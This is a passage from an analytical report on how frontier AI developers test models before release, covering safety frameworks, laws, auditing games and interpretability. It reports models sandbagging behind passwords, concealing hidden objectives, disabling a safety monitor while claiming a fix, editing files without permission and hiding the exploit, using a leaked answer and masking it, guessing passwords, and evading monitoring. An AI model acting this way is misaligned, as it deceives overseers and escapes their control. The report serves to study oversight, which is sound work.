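Frequent releases increase the amount of testing needed. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. An outside group that spent 15 days on each model, as METR did on o3, would need 60 days of testing in a 49-day period for one company alone. It would have to test several models at once or leave some out. As with Anthropic's releases, the pace does not show how long the company itself tested each model.

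To cope with rapid releases, METR built its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on its earlier work on GPT-5 instead of starting from scratch. It had already judged that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to be dangerous in the ways it was studying, so it checked whether the new model was a small improvement and concluded that it was. It then projected the trend in capabilities six months ahead so that its assessment would also cover later models, unless progress suddenly sped up.

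This method makes sense when models change gradually, but it relies on the developer to say whether anything important has changed. METR did not verify OpenAI's assurances about the model's training. The method is also better suited to capabilities, which have followed a fairly regular trend, than to misalignment, because a single badly designed training task can make a model behave badly in a way its predecessor did not.

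### Does automation make up for lost days?

OpenAI's answer to complaints about speed is that automated tests get more done in a day. It made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9, 2026, after a limited preview. In OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the company describes the preceding tests as its "most extensive evaluation period yet". They included about 700,000 GPU-hours of automated red-teaming, in which software attacks a model in search of weaknesses. (The unit is one hour's work by an A100, an older Nvidia chip, or the equivalent.)

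One such chip would need about 80 years to do that much testing, but ten thousand would need only about three days. The figure is therefore a poor guide to the length of the testing window, which OpenAI does not give in its announcement. The preview did add time. METR published its evaluation 13 days before general release, and during the preview OpenAI worked with outside organisations and selected partners to find weak points in its safeguards.

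OpenAI used the 700,000 hours of computing to look for universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of requests. Jailbreaks are a misuse problem, and a model that resists all of them could still delete the wrong files. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 for misalignment, partly by simulating past conversations, but the 700,000 hours do not measure that work.

Automation also helps with alignment tests. Anthropic could not have run its 4,100 audit sessions on Fable 5.1 by hand in any reasonable time. Automation helps less when the test itself is inadequate. METR worries that training might teach models to evade monitoring instead of behaving better. It thinks conventional pre-release tests can't check for this, because investigators would need deep access to a company's internal systems. Neither longer testing nor more computing power would be enough without that access.

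### What experts expect from the race

With so few dates available, readers may rely on expert opinion. The largest recent source is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The study ran three rounds in late 2025 and covered 24 risks. Experts rated the severity only of risks within their expertise, so each severity rating comes from fewer than the full 272 experts.

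One of the risks was "competitive dynamics", a race between developers or states that makes them more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. Assuming no new countermeasures, the experts gave it a mean severity of 3.49 for the next five years on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), which tied for the highest score among the 24 risks. On average, they put the probability of catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, at 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%). If companies and governments took pragmatic and cost-effective measures, the estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest reductions in the study.

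These ratings cannot establish that competition shortens tests. The definition includes the assumption that a race makes unsafe releases more likely, and the experts judged how bad the consequences would be. The definition also combines companies with states, and misalignment with every other way a system could be unsafe. The organisers describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. They deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic" measures short, so the 7% may combine experts' judgements of quite different policies.

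The experts' priorities also depended on the question. When they all picked their three greatest concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular choices. The study is good evidence that many specialists take the danger of a race seriously and think people can reduce it. It does not measure how long anyone tested a model, which has to be worked out from the dates.

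### Gaps in the record

There is no complete record, for any frontier developer, of when testers got access to each model and when it was released. Without one, nobody can check whether testing periods get shorter when a rival is about to launch, as the argument about competition predicts.

The available dates are a selected sample. Employees who are unhappy about a launch have more reason to call a reporter than those who thought the tests went well, while outside testers who want to be invited back have a reason to keep quiet. These biases push in opposite directions, but there is no basis for assuming they cancel out. The number of articles can also mislead, since the accounts of o3 in City AM, The Decoder and several other outlets all come from the same eight people.

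It is also hard to tell why most of the record concerns OpenAI. The company may hurry more than its competitors, or its staff may talk more and its system cards may contain more dates. The lack of similar reports about Google or Anthropic is not evidence that they test for longer.

A late safety report is another ambiguous sign. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists several hasty moves by OpenAI in the months before its troubled GPT-4o update of April 2025, including launching its Deep Research tool before publishing the safety report on it. When a report is late, the company may have finished its tests before launch and been slow to publish them, or it may have launched before the tests were finished. Outsiders can't tell which until someone publishes the test dates.

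## Company commitments and laws on testing before release

Written commitments or laws could make a company finish its tests even when it is in a hurry. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have turned parts of companies' safety policies into legal duties. But these rules mostly concern dangerous capabilities, and several companies have since loosened their commitments.

### How a safety framework works

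A frontier safety framework is a developer's plan for managing catastrophic risks from its models. The developer tests whether a new model has reached a capability threshold and adds safeguards if it has. Someone then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and Europe. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model. For weapons, a model reaches the second of three tiers if it can help someone with basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. Before deployment, OpenAI runs a set of standard tests and compares the results with scores it chose in advance. It also weighs other evidence, such as attacks on the model by human experts, and then makes a "holistic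 judgment". If too much risk remains, it does not deploy the model until it has added safeguards. The framework sets no minimum testing time, and it allows OpenAI to consult outside experts but does not require it.

The company usually makes the final decision itself. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do next. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors, must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

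Anthropic publishes these assessments every three to six months rather than with each model, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable one. Its first policy called for comprehensive tests after every three months of improvements to a model. In October 2024 Anthropic extended this to six months, because the shorter interval had led teams to test often instead of testing thoroughly and improving their methods. This supports part of the critics' case, since having to test more often may make the tests worse.

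### Thresholds for ability, not behaviour

OpenAI's tiers for loss of control describe how independently a model can work and how well it can deceive, not whether it tends to do so. A model in the second tier can reliably evade detection, for example by hiding its intentions from people who read its chain of thought. OpenAI calls most of these tiers "exploratory". Its older policy, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), concentrates on three areas of capability. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical commentary, points out that only the cyber category triggers safeguards against misalignment.

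Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. A model reaches it when people rely on the model heavily, it has access to sensitive assets, and it is capable enough to plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic then commits to describing the model's abilities, tendencies and monitoring in its risk reports. It recommends that the industry as a whole go further and make a "strong argument" that models will not carry out such sabotage. At first, that argument can rest mainly on what the models cannot do.

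Neither company sets a maximum rate of deception or unauthorised action for the models it releases. Both frameworks would allow a company to release a model that guesses passwords or deletes the wrong files, as long as catastrophe remained unlikely. A maximum would be hard to set, though, because models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation on sabotage but won't guarantee it, partly because models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

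OpenAI has since moved closer to a standard for alignment. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that the company required an alignment evaluation of GPT-6 Astra before wider internal use. Lehane does not explain what result a model needs. But OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after alignment tests, so such a check can stop a release.

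### Promises that depend on competitors

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level.

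*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports critics' view that the clause would encourage a race to the bottom. Its conditions make the clause narrower than this criticism suggests, but OpenAI alone judges whether it has met most of them. OpenAI's promise to announce the change is probably the most useful condition, since it would let outsiders see when the company had lowered its requirements because of a rival.

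Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, noted that the same revision also removed the requirement to run safety tests on fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's models. The Financial Times had reported that month that OpenAI was running such tests only on older models. If both accounts are right, OpenAI changed its commitment to match its practice instead of running the missing tests.

Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when a new version of its policy dropped the public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That commitment, stated in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), implied that the company would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had.

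Anthropic's main reason for the change was the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues describe. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) also said that the US government had been slow to act on AI safety and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build.

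The thresholds had also proved ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Development clearly moved faster than testing in this case, though the trial concerned weapons rather than alignment.

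Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a footnote to Anthropic's old promise had always contained an escape clause. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version, it could do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, acknowledged in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought the commitment was binding.

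Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking an explicit promise would have attracted public scrutiny, and a real pause would have been a convincing warning to governments. They nevertheless prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not have kept. The old policy gave the company a reason not to admit reaching a threshold, because admitting it meant expensive safeguards or a pause. The blogger thezvi is less forgiving, and in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes Anthropic as "basically giving up on hard commitments".

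Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace its entire research staff, in two situations. It will wait for a strong safety case while it is clearly ahead of every competitor. It will also wait if all competitors with similarly capable models have strong safeguards that it has not yet matched. These promises don't cover routine releases, though Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

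None of this shows that Anthropic shortened a test. The company wrote that the situation it feared, in which pausing alone would make the world less safe, had not yet arisen. Anthropic credits its old policy with pushing the company to build filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. That is good evidence that a written commitment can change what a company does, but the filters address misuse rather than misalignment.

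### Late reports and low grades

Companies have also been slow to publish their test results. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish a model card until weeks later. Goldman and Kahn reported that other safety reports had appeared months after release or not at all. Even when a company tests on time, a late report prevents outsiders from checking the tests before people start using the model.

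In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, published a new edition of its AI Safety Index. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories, relying mostly on public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause at specified danger thresholds.

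Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, which customers can modify and fit with their own safety controls. This is a reasonable defence for safeguards against misuse but a weaker one for misalignment, because a customer who downloads a model also gets any bad behaviour it learned in training. None of the three companies that failed had answered the survey, so their grades may partly reflect missing information. The institute's reviewers also include prominent critics of the industry. The reviewers' finding about pause promises is more useful than the grades because anyone can check it against the companies' published policies. The index mostly measures policies and disclosure, so a company with a C+ does not necessarily have a better-behaved model than one with a C.

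### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, and to publish a report when they release a new model. The law does not specify which tests to run or how long to test. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will require similar frameworks from January 2027, along with reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) identifies it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

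The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by attacking them to find weaknesses, and to reduce the risks they find. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply.

| Law | Publication | Testing | Audit | Permission to release | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Framework, and a report on each new model | Whatever the developer's framework promises | No | No | Yes, if it could be catastrophic |
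| New York, RAISE Act | Framework | Similar to California | No | No | Similar to California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Framework | Similar to California | Yearly, from 2028 | No | Similar to California |
| EU, AI Act and Code of Practice | Summary of framework | Required | Outside evaluation in some cases | No | Yes, as loss of control |

OpenAI's framework, which shows how these laws treat misalignment, defines severe harm to include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model could cause such harm by evading its developer's control, or by acting on its own in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A coding agent that deletes a customer's files would normally cause far less harm than that.

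The state laws make it riskier for a company to break its published framework, but the company can still rewrite the framework. OpenAI has committed to publishing important changes, and its reasons for them, within 30 days. Companies can also keep their more ambitious promises out of the document the law enforces. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework, so its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. If a company releases a model every month, a yearly audit will come too late for most of those models.

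OpenAI now supports all three state laws and has asked Congress for mandatory national requirements. Lehane wants the law to make developers monitor their models for misaligned behaviour, show that their safeguards work, and notify any organisation whose security their models breach during development or testing. OpenAI made these proposals after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and California is now suing OpenAI over the break-in. OpenAI also endorsed California's SB 813, which would set up a process for approving independent safety assessors. The bill had passed the legislature by September 2026.

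### The US government and models that can hack

The US government intervened more directly in 2026, mainly because new models had become good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

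On June 2, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which directs agencies to design a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking ability. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval, and it does not call for alignment testing.

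The 30 days are a maximum. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials pushed for 14. This is some of the more direct evidence that people in the industry have sought less time for testing, though it concerns the government's tests rather than the companies' own.

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small number of cyber defenders. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get an export licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon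 had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws. It trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked more harmless requests than before.

The government lifted the controls on June 30. Cyber Security News (2026) reported that the Commerce Department cited Anthropic's promises to report security risks and work with the government on model releases, and reserved the right to bring the controls back. The department's legal authority to impose them is doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised companies that remote access to software is not an export, and a bill in Congress would give it the power it seemed to assume it already had. An Anthropic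 customer has challenged the controls in court.

The episode shows that the government can force a company to withdraw a frontier model within days, but the government acted after release and over misuse.

OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 Sol widely but, at the government's request, began on June 26 with a small group of partners whose names it shared with officials. The request gave OpenAI extra time to test the model before its general release in July. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making such a process the "long-term default", saying it keeps the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems.

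The White House does not plan to publish the voluntary arrangement that came out of the June order. Sources told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) in August that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the public version, which would make testers less likely to examine a different checkpoint from the one released. A full 30-day review would be longer than any of METR's reported testing periods.

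The arrangement limits employees' access to a model during the review. If the limit applies to the developer's own staff, it could make misalignment harder to find, because internal use exposed Mythos Preview's most worrying behaviour.

### Proposals for shared limits

Anthropic justified dropping its pause commitment by arguing that a company that pauses alone falls behind its competitors. A limit that applied to every leading company would largely answer that objection. Williams and Freund argue that, by its own logic, Anthropic should therefore campaign harder for strong regulation. They also suggest promises that Anthropic could keep whatever its competitors did, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

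By September 2026 OpenAI was calling for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Lehane wrote that the leading companies should start building voluntary standards without waiting for governments, and that countries should adopt compatible rules. Lehane thought the most urgent subject was how companies monitor their models, and did not propose a minimum testing period.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed on November 30 that companies agree on a series of limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. The suggested measure is perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text.

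Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make models more capable without improving their text prediction. That would be a drawback for alignment, since Fable 5.1 learned to guess passwords during reinforcement learning.

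## Experiments in finding hidden misalignment, with and without interpretability

Researchers can learn little from real releases about what a short audit misses, because nobody has a complete list of a model's faults to check the results against. Auditing games avoid this problem by using a known fault. A "red team" trains the fault into a model, and a "blue team" that doesn't know what it is tries to find it with limited time and tools. These games are the most direct test of whether auditors need more time, better tools or closer access to the model.

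### Games with human auditors

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential game of this kind. Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective, then trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four blue teams found the objective. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that some of the teams used interpretability tools productively. The result is encouraging, but it comes from only one hidden objective and four teams, and the same people cannot play again once they know the answer.

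The UK AI Security Institute ran a harder game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), in which the blue team also had to recognize models that weren't sandbagging. The red team prepared five models and trained two of them to sandbag on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally. The red team also gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the blue team.

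The blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and apply probes, which are simple classifiers that check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, while coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three innocent models.

The team then had another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored a sandbagging model's full performance, which exposed the sandbagger the team had missed. But the same kind of training sometimes also improved models that were not sandbagging, and the team still classified only two of the five correctly.

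The second phase was half as long as the first and went slightly better. Taylor and colleagues attribute the improvement to the new method, but the team had already studied the same models for 160 hours, so the comparison doesn't completely separate the effect of time from that of access. After the game, when both teams knew the answers, they tried further methods and found no strong evidence that these would have won it. A few more weeks therefore probably wouldn't have let the blue team win.

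Removing sandbagging in the game was easier than detecting it, which is useful to developers who are short on time. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on correct examples of the test tasks as a precaution. They caution that sandbagging with a password may be easier to remove than sandbagging that a model develops on its own.

A human auditor at Anthropic did much better in January 2026, though the models were easier to catch. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of whether an auditor could distinguish three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work from two benign ones. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur disabled the monitor's checks for deception and reported that the service was fixed. An automated auditor first produced about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel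 Bowman, who does similar work in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to examine the results and classified all five models correctly.

The automated auditor found only one of the three saboteurs by itself. It almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but this evidence was lost when the software averaged scores and summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring transcripts, so the audit still required a person's time as well as computing power.

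Treutlein and colleagues had not trained their saboteurs to hide what they were doing, and two hours of human work were enough to catch the sabotage. In the other game, 240 person-hours were not enough to identify well-concealed sandbagging. The games also differ in other ways, but concealment seems to have mattered far more than the number of hours.

### Automated auditors

Games with human players are slow and hard to repeat, so researchers have built AI agents to play them. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes an agent that can chat with a model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. The agent solved the game designed by Marks and colleagues in 13% of attempts. It tended to get stuck on its early ideas, so Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

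The extra effort that helped here was computation, which a company can buy without delaying a release. Anthropic also found that access to interpretability tools and training-data search was key to winning the game. Anthropic had used the same game to develop the agent, so the agent's success rate might be lower on an unfamiliar fault.

Another of Anthropic's agents holds hundreds of conversations with a model at once and looks for worrying behaviour. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many transcripts it produced. Anthropic has also released Petri, an open-source tool similar to the automated auditor it uses on its own models.

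*AuditBench* compares auditing tools on a much larger set of models. Sheshadri and colleagues made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some versions agree with users who are wrong, and others subtly favour Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers then trained the models not to confess, because many had readily done so. They report that some groups of models had confessed in about half of the test prompts.

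The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could always chat with its target, and in most runs it had one other tool. Each run ended after the agent wrote 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the agent could then make ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Additional tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
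| Assisted text completion | The model continues raw text, outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | The model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | The agent chooses the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| Petri summaries | The agent reads the results of an automated audit | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool alters internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

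The three best methods all used a separate AI model to write many varied prompts. Without that model, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the agent often didn't use them. It never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it.

One set of models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. The agent rarely discovered this in ordinary chat. When the agent had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic. The agent then tested how the model treated such users. With this tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the model's training.

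Interpretability helped mainly with the easier models. The five tools that work with a model's internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confession. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Misleading output can waste an auditor's effort. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent followed these false leads.

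The tools helped least with the models that were best at concealment, which had learned from examples of the behaviour and received the stronger training against confession. The agent succeeded in only 22.2% of runs on these models, averaged across tools, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

### Time or access?

None of these experiments gave two groups the same models and tools but different amounts of time, which would be the cleanest test of whether delay helps. The limited evidence suggests that access matters more than time. Being able to train the models helped the British blue team, and Anthropic's agent relied on training data and internal activity to find the objective planted by Marks and colleagues. Outside testers who can only send prompts to a model may gain less from an extra two weeks than from being able to search its training data. *AuditBench*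 is a partial exception because its three best tools don't require access to a model's internals, though they require more control over its input and output than a normal chat service allows.

The clearest reason to allow more time for testing is that short checks can miss rare faults, such as the reckless behaviour that the 24-hour check of Claude Mythos Preview missed. But some of the remedies Anthropic identified would not require a longer check. It wants to rehearse the tests on an earlier snapshot and run more of them inside the software its coding agents use.

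### Planted faults and natural ones

Red teams usually plant a fault by training a finished model on a narrow set of examples or documents, which can leave unusually clear traces. In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models to promote Lunaria Mousse, a fictional dessert brand. They then applied a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that breaks a model's internal activity into "features", many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. The features most associated with the planted objective responded to phrases such as "signature mousse cakes".

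An auditor who saw this would hardly need to interpret it. But the researchers already had transcripts in which the models displayed the objective, and a real auditor might not have any.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's open model Gemma said that a function generated random whole numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The names of the function's inputs, "max" and "min", had misled it. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses with those names, but in only one of 30 after the researchers changed them to "a" and "b".

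The researchers used an automated system to collect thousands of cases like this one. They asked AI agents to predict whether a particular change to a prompt would alter the model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the transcript, while others could also use one of three interpretability tools, all of which had helped in earlier auditing games. None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same with agents from three companies, and it did not change after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

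The tools usually detected both the relevant feature of the prompt and the behaviour it produced, but rarely the connection between them. One tool describes internal activity in English, and its descriptions explicitly included the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the change to the prompt made a difference. In an auditing game, by contrast, internal activity related to mousse is suspicious because nothing in the prompt explains it.

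This is strong evidence against assuming that success with planted faults will carry over to natural ones, but it doesn't show that interpretability is useless. The two main target models were much smaller than frontier models. The agents could read internal activity but not alter it, because altering it would have been close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The test also covered only behaviour that a simple change to the prompt can explain, and auditors may need interpretability most when no such change exists.

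Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones. The red team in the sandbagging game was trying to defeat the auditors. It trained the models directly to sandbag, so they did not need to reason about it in writing, where someone might have noticed. Success rates in auditing games are therefore useful for comparing methods but poor estimates of how many faults a real audit will catch.

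How honestly a model explains itself also affects which methods work. *Pando* (2026) tested models built to explain their behaviour faithfully, misleadingly or not at all. When the explanations were faithful, questioning the model worked at least as well as every interpretability method. For the other models, the paper highlights gradient-based attribution, which estimates how strongly each part of the input influences the output.

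### Amodei's race

Amodei is concerned with whether interpretability tools will improve quickly enough. Developers set the conditions for training but do not design the internal mechanisms that emerge from it, so, he argues, they cannot reliably predict or rule out behaviour such as deception. Questioning the model is a weak test for deception, much like asking people whether they are terrorists.

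By April 2025, Anthropic's researchers had identified more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, though Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. They had also begun to trace circuits, or chains of features. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, its "Dallas" feature activates "Texas", which helps to activate "Austin". Amodei hoped this work would lead to a kind of brain scan that would be highly likely to find a wide range of faults, including tendencies to lie or seek power.

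Amodei expected such a scan within five to ten years, but thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. If both forecasts were right, companies would deploy extremely capable models years before anyone could inspect them properly.

Amodei therefore called for more research, including by Anthropic's competitors, and for rules requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability before release. He opposed making the scans compulsory while the methods were immature. He also supported restricting chip exports to China, which could give democratic countries a lead of a year or two, and suggested using part of that lead to improve interpretability before building the most powerful systems. The restrictions would also hold back some of Anthropic's competitors, which is a reason to examine this part of the argument carefully.

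This is a case for slowing the whole frontier by months or years. Testing one model for two more weeks would help little, because the testers would still have much the same tools. A company could also allow ample time for each release and still be losing Amodei's race if its models improved faster than its methods of understanding them.

Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The negative result from Karvonen and colleagues, all at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, makes that goal look ambitious.

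### What interpretability has added to release decisions

Developers already use interpretability to examine models, though it cannot yet provide a complete scan. Karvonen and colleagues note that Anthropic used it in the September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to look for signs that the model recognised tests without mentioning it. The April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview gives a much fuller account.

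During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts and measured the activity of features linked to deception, reward hacking and other concerns. It flagged transcripts with unusually high activity, used Claude to sort them into groups, and had people review the most worrying ones. In one flagged episode, the model had to delete some files but lacked the tool to do so because of a bug, so it emptied them instead. As it considered emptying them, a feature that Anthropic labels "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active.

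The model's solution was valid, so a test that checked only the result would have passed it. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding the model for ignoring what it internally represented as a restriction could encourage it to ignore other restrictions. The company sometimes corrected training problems it found this way. Finding problems during training is probably the best use of interpretability in the system card, because the company can then prevent a fault instead of looking for it shortly before release.

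Interpretability also clarified known incidents. An early version of Mythos Preview found a way to edit files without permission and designed the exploit to disable itself afterwards. The transcript alone would have left more doubt about why, because a comment in the code gave the innocent explanation that disabling the exploit would keep later file comparisons clean. But features linked to concealment and manipulation were active, and the tool that translates internal activity into English described the step as a "cleanup to avoid detection".

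In another incident, the model ran a search that was too broad and saw the answer to its task, which it was not supposed to see. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Features linked to cheating became active once the answer appeared. The model used the answer and widened its margin of error to avoid suspicion. Its written reasoning had already revealed the cover-up, so interpretability mainly helped separate the accident from the deception that followed.

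Anthropic also altered the model's internal activity to see what influenced destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Strengthening patterns associated with being peaceful or relaxed made these actions more common, apparently because the model deliberated less, while strengthening patterns associated with frustration or perfectionism made them less common. Behavioural tests alone would not have shown this, but the finding is hard to use to correct the model's behaviour. For instance, strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" often led the model to refuse a dangerous step.

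Anthropic acknowledges that these methods have limits. The translation tool can invent details, so Anthropic gives more weight to ideas that appear repeatedly in its output. The company did most of this work on early versions of the model, which may not have behaved like the final one. It also struggled to use the model's internals to explain why training had made some bad behaviour more common. In some cases, a simple search of the training data for key phrases or commands was more helpful.

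Some interpretability work can be done in a very short test. During the 24-hour check of Mythos Preview, the team repeated its automated audit while suppressing the model's internal signs of evaluation awareness. Detailed studies of individual incidents take longer, and were part of an assessment that took many hundreds of hours of expert time.

The effect on release decisions is less clear. Anthropic found evidence inside Fable 5 that the model was aware its reckless actions were transgressive while it took them, and released it anyway. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" because of recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, not because of a discovery inside the model.

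### Catching faults and certifying safety

A sceptic could accept all of these findings and still argue that no audit can certify a model as safe, however long the company delays its release. The strongest reason is that auditors rely most on interpretability when they have no other way to check its results. If a tool indicates that a model is secretly reasoning about its grader, auditors have no known answer to compare that result with. A clean result is even harder to interpret, because the model may be safe or the tool may have missed something.

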